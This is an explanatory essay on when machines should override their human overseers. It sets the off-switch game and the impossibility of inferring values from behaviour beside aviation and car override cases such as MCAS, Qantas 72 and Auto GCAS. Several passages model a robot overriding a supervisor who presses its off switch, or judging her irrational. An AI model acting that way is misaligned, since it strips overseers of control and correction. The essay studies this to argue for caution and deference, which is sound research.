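| Rationally | Pressing in the study and not pressing in the hall, for their own sake | Let her press |

The first two rows call for opposite actions, yet a rational owner with one set of values and an anti-rational owner with the opposite set press the switch at exactly the same moments. If the robot starts with a 1 per cent chance that she is anti-rational, and has no other information about her papers, it will still give that explanation 1 per cent after ten thousand piles, because both explanations predict every press. (Armstrong and Mindermann also list the last row with both signs reversed, in which she hates everything she does and always picks what she hates.)

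Any reward function fits any behaviour, because whatever the human overseer wants, she could have a planner that ignores her wants and produces the behaviour the machine has seen. More observation does not help, because the theorem holds even if the machine knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

The possible losses are large. Suppose that clearing the study is worth either 8 or −8 to the owner and the robot cannot tell which. Whether it clears the study or leaves it alone, it may do 8 worse than the best choice. Tossing a coin to decide would limit the expected shortfall to 4, whichever value is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever policy a machine follows, some possible reward function leaves it with at least half of the worst shortfall it could have suffered.

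In the off-switch game, the robot can judge whether the human is rational or anti-rational only by relying on its prior belief about U. With μ = σ = 1, it expects a rational human to press the switch 15.9 per cent of the time and an anti-rational one to press it 84.1 per cent of the time. Each press therefore multiplies the odds that she is anti-rational by 5.3, and three presses in a row would raise the probability from 1 per cent to 60 per cent. But if the robot's prior belief about what she wants is wrong, it will judge her irrational because she disagrees with it, as in the loop described earlier.

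### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine following the same rule would not reject the theory that its owner is anti-rational, even though that theory looks contrived.

They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). A program that searches for the highest-valued option is about as long as one that searches for the lowest, and a list of values is about as long as the same list with the signs reversed. A rational owner and an anti-rational owner with the opposite values are therefore about equally simple explanations.

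The reflex explanation may even be simpler than the true one. Any planner and reward function that fit the owner's behaviour must together be enough to reproduce it, so a program for the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The reflex explanation consists of that shortest program and almost nothing else. A sensible account of her would also have to specify which of her choices were mistakes and how serious each was.

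Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate explanations are close to the shortest possible, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. (In a language built for the purpose, the true explanation could have the shortest code.) They only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, and support this by pointing to how much detail a full account of human bias would need. For example, anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to affect what people will pay, appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sign reversal is enough to make the case against simplicity without this conjecture, since a machine that cannot tell a person's values from their exact opposite has no basis for overriding that person.

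Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the degenerate explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out the reflex, but not a sensible explanation with the signs of both the planner and the reward function reversed.

### Assuming particular kinds of error

A machine can make progress if its designers tell it something about how people make mistakes. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) allowed for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting as well as random noise. People who discount hyperbolically overvalue whatever is available immediately. Suppose the value of a reward is divided by 1 + d, where d is the delay in days. Then $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, but a month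 beforehand the same rewards are worth 3.23 and 3.44. Someone who discounts like this plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when it becomes available.

Their program estimated a simulated person's tastes, beliefs, discounting and noisiness together from her walks through a small town to lunch. In one set of three walks, she ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A program that allowed only for noise inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The full program gave a 59 per cent chance that she preferred the café, because on the second walk she had taken a long detour around the doughnut shop. Unlike a doughnut lover, a person who expects to give in to temptation has a reason to take that detour.

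When Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to 50 people, 54 per cent said that the walker preferred the café. They call this a majority, but an even split is within their seven-point margin of error. A larger group of 120, who knew that the walker had accurate information and had seen her choose the café before, rated temptation as the most plausible explanation of similar walks. Without that background, people more often explained the walks by false beliefs (perhaps the walker didn't know that a closer shop was open) or by ordinary preferences. The program also ranked false beliefs and preferences above temptation.

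The program avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result because it excludes most of the explanations that the theorem allows. Its noise setting ranges only from random choice to perfect choice, so it cannot represent an anti-rational walker. This restriction is reasonable, but the designers assumed it, and the accuracy of the program's answers depends on how well they anticipated the errors a walker might make.

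### Learning the errors from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to have a machine learn people's biases instead of giving it a list of them. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. A machine that attributed her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can do it again.

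Shah and colleagues used a neural network to learn how a person plans, assuming that she plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption is not enough, because someone who always minimises the opposite of her values is also consistent. They therefore tested two further assumptions. In one version, the machine knew what the person wanted in some of the tasks, so it could learn her biases there and apply what it learned to the other tasks. In the other version, the machine initially assumed that she was close to rational and adjusted from there.

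They simulated 12 kinds of people, including short-sighted, overconfident and time-inconsistent ones, each with and without random noise, and had them navigate small grid worlds. The machine then inferred what each person wanted and acted on it. The table shows how much of the maximum reward it obtained on average:

| What the machine assumed | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The person always chooses the best option | 67% |
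| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| It learns her biases, and knows her goals in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 90% |
| It learns her biases, starting from near-rationality | 86% |
| It learns her biases, with no starting point | 3% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility result. With no starting point, the system obtained almost nothing, yet it predicted people's next moves better than any other version. For the rational demonstrator, it predicted 72 per cent of moves in new grids, against 64 per cent for the version that started from near-rationality. Accurate prediction is therefore poor evidence that a machine has learned someone's values.

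Shah and colleagues are cautious about the better results because a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm. They conclude that this loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit of learning people's biases. Their detailed figures support that conclusion only for the six simulated people whose choices involved no randomness. For them, an exact planner that assumed rationality obtained about 96 per cent of the reward, and the learned planner with known goals obtained about 87 per cent. For the six noisy simulated people, the exact planner obtained 48 per cent and the learned one 92 per cent. Since real people are noisy, learning their biases looks more promising than the paper's summary suggests, although none of these tests involved real people.

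Overseers of an off switch could supply the known goals through drills. Managers could sometimes plant an action that everyone agrees is harmful or harmless, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. The machine could then measure how a supervisor errs on those actions and correct for it elsewhere. This works only if the supervisor decides the same way when the stakes are real. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people plan alike across tasks, since people often have different habits for different jobs.

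### What happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong

Any such assumption will be somewhat inaccurate. Hong and colleagues prove that better models of people guarantee more accurate estimates of their values, but their theorem assumes that the data identify one true reward function. They call this assumption "rather strong" and treat it as a separate problem, which is the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Designers can therefore use the theorem to judge how much a small error in the model matters only after something else has ruled out the anti-rational double, a person with the opposite reward function who behaves the same way.

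Within that limit, their test with real people is encouraging. Ten volunteers steered a spacecraft towards a landing pad in a simple video game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A machine that assumed they were near-perfect pilots was wrong about where they were trying to land. Its error shrank steadily as the researchers blended in a model trained to imitate the volunteers, and there was no sign that a small inaccuracy in the model produced a large mistake about the goal. But the machine had only one number to infer, and the volunteers' goal was never in doubt. Hong and colleagues also warn that relying on the guarantee where its conditions fail could produce a catastrophically wrong inference without anyone noticing.

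A machine can also be wrong about the options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys the more expensive of two packages because she couldn't assess the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't know this learns that she values flashy packaging. In the paper's worst case, the robot believes that she gave the worst possible feedback for her true values, and so moves strongly towards the opposite ones. An off switch invites this error because it offers so few options. A supervisor who only wants the robot to slow down may have no other way to tell it, and a robot that wrongly assumes she could have asked will infer too much from the press.

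### Borrowing what people know about mistakes

People routinely infer each other's goals and often agree about who has made a mistake. The impossibility result also applies to them, so they must be relying on shared assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and regard them as the solution. A machine with the same assumptions could reject the idea that its owner is anti-rational as quickly as people would.

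This is a good reply to the extreme cases, since nobody seriously thinks the owner wants to lose her passport and keeps failing to. But overriding people also requires agreement about ordinary cases, where assumptions are less widely shared. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

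A machine might instead look at how someone reached her decision. In a poker example from the same paper, Alice has a hand that only one other hand could beat, and her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think he is probably bluffing, given the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his confidence means he has the winning hand. She makes the same call either way, but she reasons from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behaviour in the second. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code might show which reasoning she used, provided the labels in the code meant what they seemed to mean. Because she is human, someone would have to work out what her brain activity represents.

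### What language models assume about people

Language models learn from human writing, so they may have absorbed people's ideas about error. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 against two sets of psychological data.

In the first test, the models predicted which of two gambles people would choose in 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. People's choices correlated at 0.48 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with that rule and only 0.61 with people's actual choices. Stronger models generally predicted more rational choices. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to the human data.

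In the second test, the models inferred preferences from choices. They ranked 47 choices between bundles of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with that of human participants at 0.97, or 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the sweets. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, and the models appear to have learned this assumption instead of how people behave.

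A model that expects people to act rationally would treat a press of the off switch as good evidence that the action was bad. This favours deference, much like deliberately assuming a rational overseer, but here nobody chose the assumption or checked how far it extends. The model would also mistake a consistent bias for a value. Because human reviewers share the expectation of rationality, they may find the model's account of someone's motives convincing when it is wrong.

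People do not always make this assumption, as the experiment with walks to lunch shows. There, they could see a detour or a change of direction that suggested temptation or ignorance, whereas a single choice between sweets gives no such sign. Liu and colleagues note that their own tasks are abstract, and that they did not compare the models' predictions about gambles with people's predictions of the same choices.

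Newer work suggests that this is changing, although it concerns the models' own decisions more than their view of people. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested many models with experiments from economics and psychology designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people on questions of preference, but often gave the rational answer on questions of belief. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that models' choices follow prospect theory, a well-known description of how people handle gains and losses. Wording had a very different effect in scenarios about sport or military activity than in those about economics or careers.

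When GPT-4o played the part of a person, its choices were almost as rational as those it predicted people would make. If the two are also linked in newer models, those models may now make more realistic assumptions about human preferences. Testing that would mean repeating Liu and colleagues' experiments on current models. Even then, the grid-world results show that a system can predict choices well and still be wrong about the reasons for them, and *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues against crediting language models with such explanations.

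### Slips, false beliefs and temptations

A mistake is easiest to identify when the person retracts it at once, as when she presses the switch, says "oops" and turns the robot back on. The robot must still assume that her retraction is more reliable than her press. If both were equally likely to be lapses, they would cancel out, and for the robot with μ = σ = 1 the chance that the action was good would return to its original 84 per cent. If she lapses 10 per cent of the time on her first reaction but only 1 per cent of the time on reflection, the same sequence raises that chance to 98 per cent. Nearly everyone would accept that second thoughts are more reliable after a slip of the finger, so a machine can safely make this assumption.

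But a robot that obeyed when she pressed the off switch would have lost only the few seconds before she turned it back on. Turning it back on both shows that the press was a mistake and corrects it, so the robot has little to gain by overriding her, unless it is doing something that cannot be interrupted safely even for a moment.

False beliefs are also fairly easy to identify if the machine can talk. Suppose the owner presses the off switch because she thinks her passport is in the pile, but the robot knows it is in a drawer and tells her. If she then lets the robot continue, pressing the switch was a mistake by her own standards. If she presses it again, she may not believe the robot, or she may have another reason. This method requires her to keep the final say, because the robot uses her response to tell the error from the preference.

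Mistakes are harder to tell from preferences when the choice involves risk. Suppose a robot's task is worth 1 if it goes well but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident worth −500. The task is worth about 0.5 on average, yet the supervisor switches the robot off. She may be making a factual error, believing that the chance of an accident is higher than 1 in 501. Or she may accept the robot's figure but consider the accident more than 999 times as bad as the task is good, in which case the robot is wrong about her values. In either case she would press the off switch. Asking her for her estimate of the probability helps, but people who worry about an accident may also overstate how likely it is.

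Temptation is harder still to classify, because the person's own wishes conflict. Suppose someone asks an assistant to keep her working on her tax return, then switches it off every evening after ten minutes. The program by Evans and colleagues would tend to treat the plan as her real preference and switching off as weakness, because it defines preferences as what she would want if delay did not matter. Another observer might say that the plan was unrealistic and that she learns this again each evening. Asking her may not settle which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

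## What happened when aircraft and cars overrode their operators

Almost no pilot wants to fly into a hillside, and almost no driver wants to hit the car in front. A machine that prevents such crashes can treat the operator's course as a mistake without first working out her values, the step at which a robot fails in harder cases. Airliners have carried such machines since the late 1980s, and accident investigators have examined their failures in detail.

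In transport, the two players of the off-switch game swap roles. The human is already acting and the machine decides whether to step in, so deferring means leaving her at the controls. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, e the probability that she would then fail to avoid it in the time left, L the loss from a crash, and c the cost of stepping in needlessly. If stepping in always prevents the crash, the machine's incentive to defer is

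Δ = (1 − p·e)·c − p·e·L

As before, this is the expected harm from the machine's mistakes minus the expected harm from the human's. Taking over is better when p·e is above c/(c + L). If a crash is a thousand times as bad as a needless intervention, a chance of about one in a thousand is enough. If a needless intervention can itself destroy the aircraft, c equals L and the chance has to be above one half. Engineers choose the conditions for intervention beforehand and regulators approve them. The systems described here do not do this calculation while operating.

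### Limits that hold and limits that yield

In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Since the A320 entered service in 1988, Airbus has used those computers to enforce limits that a pilot cannot exceed in normal operation. The computers keep the wing from stalling however hard she pulls on the sidestick. They also stop her from banking beyond 67 degrees or, with the flaps up, from pulling more than 2.5 g (2.5 times the force of gravity). Boeing's 777 and 787 have similar limits, but pilots can exceed them by applying enough force to the controls. When a 777 banks past 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can keep rolling by pushing harder.

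Airbus designs its aircraft on the assumption that a pilot who wants to go past the limit is wrong. Frightened pilots often are wrong, and on an Airbus they can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly all the lift the wing can give without stalling. US investigators found that this protection helped the crew who landed an A320 on the Hudson River in 2009, although another function of the same software reduced the effect of the captain's last attempt to raise the nose.

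Boeing's design lets pilots exceed the computer's limits, for the rare case in which the pilot is right to do so. In 1985 a China Airlines 747, an older type without such limits, fell about 30,000 feet before its crew recovered with a pull of about 5 g. The pull damaged the aircraft, but everyone survived. Airbus's computers would have limited the crew to half that force. They might also have prevented the dive, so the case does not settle which design is better.

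A limit that yields to force also has the advantage that force is evidence the operator means the command. A Boeing pilot who pushes hard against a resisting control is unlikely to be doing it by accident, although she may still be wrong. The passenger in the toll-road example had no way to tell the car that she meant her order.

Airbus pilots can turn off the limits too, but it takes longer. In 2014 two frozen sensors on a Lufthansa A321 caused its computers to push the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew kept it level by holding the stick back, then turned off the limits by switching off one of the units that supplied the computers with air data.

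### The F-16 that pulls up by itself

In 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness during a turn of more than 8 g. His jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet while his instructor radioed him to recover. Less than four seconds before impact, the jet rolled upright and climbed without his input. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had taken over, according to *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article for the US Air Force's *Airman* magazine. The system predicts the aircraft's path from its position and motion and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it first prompts the pilot to act. If he does nothing, it rolls the wings level, pulls 5 g and then returns control to him.

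All three quantities in the model support taking over here. The prediction is reliable because it depends on the laws of motion and a map, so p is close to one. An unconscious pilot cannot save himself in four seconds, so e is also close to one. A needless pull-up usually does no more harm than spoiling a manoeuvre.

The Air Force also had accident data, which gave it evidence about e that didn't depend on the machine's estimates of its pilots. A crash leaves little doubt about who was wrong, unlike a disagreement between a robot and its overseer. The Air Force had once halted the programme, partly because it misread this data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the earlier analysis had counted accidents without dividing them by flying hours. With the hours included, he could show that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too slowly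 or were incapacitated.

In trials that ended in 2010, the automatic ground collision avoidance system made 1,670 pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. By a standard statistical rule, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 560. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because the page is older. For comparison, DefenceTalk reports that 34 controllable F-16s crashed into the ground between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people.

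Both counts come from organisations that developed the system, and a count of saves doesn't measure how often the system took over unnecessarily. But taking control from an unconscious pilot whose aircraft is heading for the ground is a very clear case of a justified override.

The designers ranked three rules for the system:

1. Do no harm, for example by putting the aircraft out of control.
2. Do not interfere with low flying, attack runs or close formation.
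3. Prevent collisions.

The system's purpose therefore comes last, much as the task does in Nayebi's list of weights. The second rule exists because pilots fly close to the ground on purpose. Without such a rule, operators often ignore or disable collision warnings that go off too readily, according to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) of how to bring the system to light aircraft. If a needless pull-up leads a pilot to switch the system off, he also loses every later rescue, which makes c larger than it looks.

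The main way to avoid needless pull-ups is to act as late as possible. A pilot who is diving on purpose will normally pull out before the last moment, so the longer he waits, the less likely it is that the dive is deliberate. Waiting therefore lets the system tell mistakes from deliberate dives without a theory of what the pilot wants. A system that can pull harder can wait longer. A light aircraft's autopilot generally pulls less than 2 g, so it has to start earlier than a fighter's, when the pilot may still intend to turn away. In test flights totalling 61.3 hours, LeClair and colleagues found that an experimental system for light aircraft could keep needless activations low with gentler pulls than engineers had expected, if it could choose among several escape routes. The tests also revealed critical deficiencies in its software.

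LeClair and colleagues distinguish nuisance activations from unsafe ones. An activation is a nuisance if it is inappropriate or unnecessary but the pilot doesn't have to do anything to stay safe, and unsafe if the situation would become dangerous unless she stepped in. They want the system to pass its commands through an ordinary autopilot, which moves the controls only at normal rates whatever commands it receives, and they want the pilot to be able to disconnect it. Both measures keep c small even when p is wrong.

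### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its computers pushed the nose down. The aircraft was in no danger of stalling, and the crew had done nothing wrong. The movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

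The computers were reacting to false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls, and lowering the nose is the right response. The A330 has three units that measure it, and the computers normally used the average of the first two. If either reading differed greatly from the others, the computers ignored it and relied on a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well against a single false spike, but one unit was producing many, and when two came 1.2 seconds apart, the computers could use the second.

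The unit also labelled the spikes as valid, so the computers had no sign that anything was wrong. It had built-in tests for almost every fault its makers could foresee, but not for this one, in which it probably attached one measurement's label to another's value. In the model's terms, p was 0 and the computers acted as if it were 1.

The captain pulled back on his stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. The command to pitch down lasted less than two seconds, and the aircraft lost 650 feet before he returned it to its original altitude. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later. The crew diverted to the nearest suitable airport and landed safely.

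This is the clearest example of a machine that treated wrong information as certain. It is also the only known case in which this flaw changed an aircraft's path in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. The ATSB concluded that this rate was within the certification limits for an event this severe. Nobody can count the stalls that the protection prevented in the same period, but if it prevented even one fatal crash, it prevented more harm than it caused. Airbus redesigned the software so that the same sequence could not recur.

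### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of the 737 MAX also began with a false angle-of-attack reading. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both, a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots correctly tried to raise it.

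Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. When the measured angle was too large, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. On the Lion Air flight, the sensor it used read about 21 degrees too high. On the Ethiopian flight, one sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the other stayed near 15. Comparing the two sensors would have shown that one was wrong, but not which one.

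MCAS also made no use of what the pilots did. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times with the switches on his control column, and each time it started again after a short pause. A robot in the supervision model would have treated those corrections as evidence that the sensor was wrong. If each correction were right nine times in ten and the errors were independent, three corrections would multiply the odds against the sensor by 729. That figure is too high because a confused pilot may repeat the same error, but 20 corrections should still have counted as some evidence against the sensor.

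Boeing expected pilots to regain control by cutting power to the motor that moves the tail. The evening before the Lion Air crash, a crew flying the same aircraft with the same fault did this and flew on to their destination. They had a third pilot riding in the cockpit. The next crew faced the fault without a third pilot and did not switch the motor off. The Ethiopian crew did switch it off, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail's manual wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

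Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. A US congressional inquiry reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. US safety investigators criticised the company for not testing how pilots would cope with the several alarms that a faulty sensor sets off at once. Boeing also did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manuals. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped nose-down movements of the tail, but it did not stop MCAS, even though Boeing is known for limits that pilots can override by force.

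MCAS could cause the kind of crash it was supposed to help prevent, so c was as large as L, and p·e had to be above one half to justify an override. A single unchecked sensor could not provide that much confidence. Boeing had also underestimated how often pilots would fail to correct MCAS. The simple formula leaves out this second human error rate, which designers need to know if they rely on people to undo a wrong override in time.

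The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing revised MCAS. The system now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts itself off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too far, and it cannot move the tail further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column.

### The crew who followed the controller

Humans overruled a correct automated instruction before two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002. A Tupolev airliner carrying many schoolchildren and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet at night. Both had the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges signals between aircraft to coordinate which should climb and which should descend. TCAS gave the pilots instructions but did not move the controls.

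TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference, the controller ordered the Tupolev to descend at about the same time. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending, while the 757's crew followed TCAS and also descended. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, and all 71 people on board died.

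The controller's order would probably have worked if the 757 had stayed level, because the Tupolev would have passed beneath it. But he was working alone and did not know what TCAS instructions either crew had received. His situation resembles that of the user in the partially observable off-switch game who cannot see the assistant's code.

The Tupolev's pilots had reason to be unsure whether to obey TCAS or the controller. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the German investigators found international rules on TCAS ambiguous, and that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* says that the final report blamed both the controller and the pilots. The investigators concluded in BFU's *Investigation Report* (2004) that crews must follow TCAS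 without delay and tell the controller afterwards. Checking with the controller first could use up the time needed to avoid a collision, and the system makes sense only if every crew complies. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it.

In the model, p was high and a needless climb of a few hundred feet would have done little harm, so the machine's instruction should have taken priority. The crew also had only half a minute, which was enough time to obey but not to settle a disagreement. At Überlingen, whether the Tupolev should have climbed also depended on what the other crew would do, which the off-switch game cannot represent because it has only one human. A fixed rule that everyone follows can be safer than letting each pilot judge whether the controller or the machine is more reliable, even if some pilots would judge well.

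### Cars that brake by themselves

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras, radar or both to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver has not. Its benefits are easier to measure than those of aircraft systems because cars crash more often. In 2025 a partnership of US carmakers, the federal road safety regulator and the research organisation MITRE compared cars with and without AEB, using data on about 98 million vehicles. AEB reduced crashes into the back of another vehicle by 49 per cent. The reduction was 46 per cent for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 per cent for 2021 to 2023.

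The results for pedestrians are weaker. The same partnership found 9 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians. An earlier study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, found 27 per cent fewer overall but no benefit on unlit roads at night. When the camera images are poor, p is uncertain, and the system must either miss real dangers or brake for false ones.

Some AEB systems brake when there is no hazard. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article for lorry drivers, reports complaints of braking for the shadows of bridges and for guardrails on bends. In 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating certain Freightliner lorries after 18 complaints, some of which described the lorry stopping completely in its lane. A sudden stop in traffic can cause the kind of collision that AEB is meant to prevent, so c is far larger than the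 driver's annoyance.

Emergencies are so rare that even an accurate system may be wrong most of the times it brakes. Suppose, for illustration, that one approach to another car in 100,000 would end in a crash, and that the system wrongly brakes on one safe approach in 10,000. Then about ten of every eleven interventions are needless, even if the system never misses a real emergency. The interventions are still worthwhile overall if a crash is more than ten times as bad as a needless stop. But the driver will probably experience several false alarms before the system helps her, and may want to turn it off.

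Higher speeds make false braking harder to avoid. A car travelling at speed v and slowing at a rate a has to start braking v/(2a) seconds before it would otherwise hit a stationary obstacle. At 0.9 g, hard braking on a dry road, this is about 0.6 seconds at 25 mph and 1.6 seconds at 62 mph. With 1.6 seconds left, a driver who plans to steer round the obstacle may still have time to do so, so the system has to brake or hold off before her actions show whether she is making a mistake. The F-16 avoids this problem by pulling up hard, but tyre grip limits how hard a car can brake.

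Most automatic emergency braking (AEB) systems let the driver take over by steering or pressing the accelerator firmly. The international standard that the EU applies to cars allows such actions to interrupt the braking. If there is an off switch, the standard requires at least two deliberate steps to turn the system off. The system comes back on at the next start. US regulators went further in their 2024 rule and barred carmakers from fitting a control whose only purpose is to disable AEB, except in vehicles such as police cars. Drivers therefore have more authority over a single intervention than over the system as a whole.

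### Speed limits that the driver can exceed

The EU also requires intelligent speed assistance, which reads the speed limit from road signs, maps or both. If the driver exceeds the limit, the car may sound a warning, make the accelerator pedal vibrate or push back, or gently reduce power. The driver can still exceed the limit by pressing the pedal harder, or switch the system off until the car is next started.

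The model supports this softer approach. Speeding rarely leads to a crash within seconds, so the machine has time to warn the driver and let her decide. The system's information is also less certain. The EU's tests accept a system that identifies the correct limit over 90 per cent of the distance driven, so a car that passes may still read a 30 km/h sign from a side road while it is on a motorway. Forcing the car to slow down there could be very dangerous, whereas a warning does little harm. And unlike a driver about to hit a wall, someone who is speeding may know exactly what she is doing. The machine cannot determine whether she is overtaking, rushing a passenger to hospital, or simply likes to drive fast at some risk to others.

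### American and European rules

Since July 2024, all new cars in the EU have needed speed assistance and automatic emergency braking (AEB) that responds to other vehicles. Since July 2026, their AEB must also respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Each requirement took effect two years earlier for newly approved models. The regulation requires that drivers be able to override both systems.

The US has no requirement in effect for automatic emergency braking (AEB) in cars. Twenty manufacturers promised in 2016 to fit it to at least 95 per cent of their vehicles, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now done so for vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The promise set a low standard, since a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph. Many current systems do much better.

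The federal rule of May 2024 is much more demanding. It requires a car to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and apply the brakes at up to 90 mph if a collision with a vehicle is imminent (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The car must also pass two tests in which there is nothing to brake for, one of which involves driving over a steel plate in the road. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

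Carmakers challenged the automatic emergency braking rule in court in January 2025, and the case is on hold. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final rule, although NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes the proposal as an extension. NHTSA says that 2025 models still have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It has asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops.

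The dispute is largely about how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, the carmakers' trade association says the rule as written would make cars behave unpredictably and frustrate drivers. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates consider the delay unnecessary. The braking distances above lend some support to the carmakers' objection at 62 mph, but they do not explain poor performance in the dark, which better sensors could improve.

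### When overriding works

These cases may show that overrides work when the task is narrow, time is short, the sensors are reliable and the human can regain control. The table compares each case with those conditions.

| Case | Narrow task | Real emergency with little time | Reliable sensors | Human can regain control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pilots and aircraft saved |
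| Qantas 72 | Yes | No | No | Within seconds | Injuries |
| 737 MAX | Yes | No | No | With great difficulty | Two fatal crashes |
| Überlingen | Yes | Yes | Yes | TCAS only advised | Fatal crash after one crew disobeyed |
| AEB | Yes | Usually | Mostly | Yes | About half of rear-end crashes prevented |

The pattern holds, but one of the four conditions, a narrow task, does not explain why some systems succeeded and others failed, because all of them had one. A narrow task still matters because it lets engineers define a correct response and test for it. MCAS had one of the narrowest tasks, yet its designers misjudged what would happen when its only input was wrong.

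A faulty sensor can make a machine wrong about both the danger and how long it can safely wait. The computers on Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX responded to an emergency that existed only in their data. Separate sensors therefore help more than better reasoning from one sensor, but they are not a complete defence. Two of the Lufthansa aircraft's three sensors froze at the same time and outvoted the one that worked.

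Operators who can regain control can limit the harm when everything else has failed. The Qantas captain had a working aircraft again within seconds, while the MAX crews had to counter a program that kept restarting. One Lion Air crew survived the same fault by switching off the motor.

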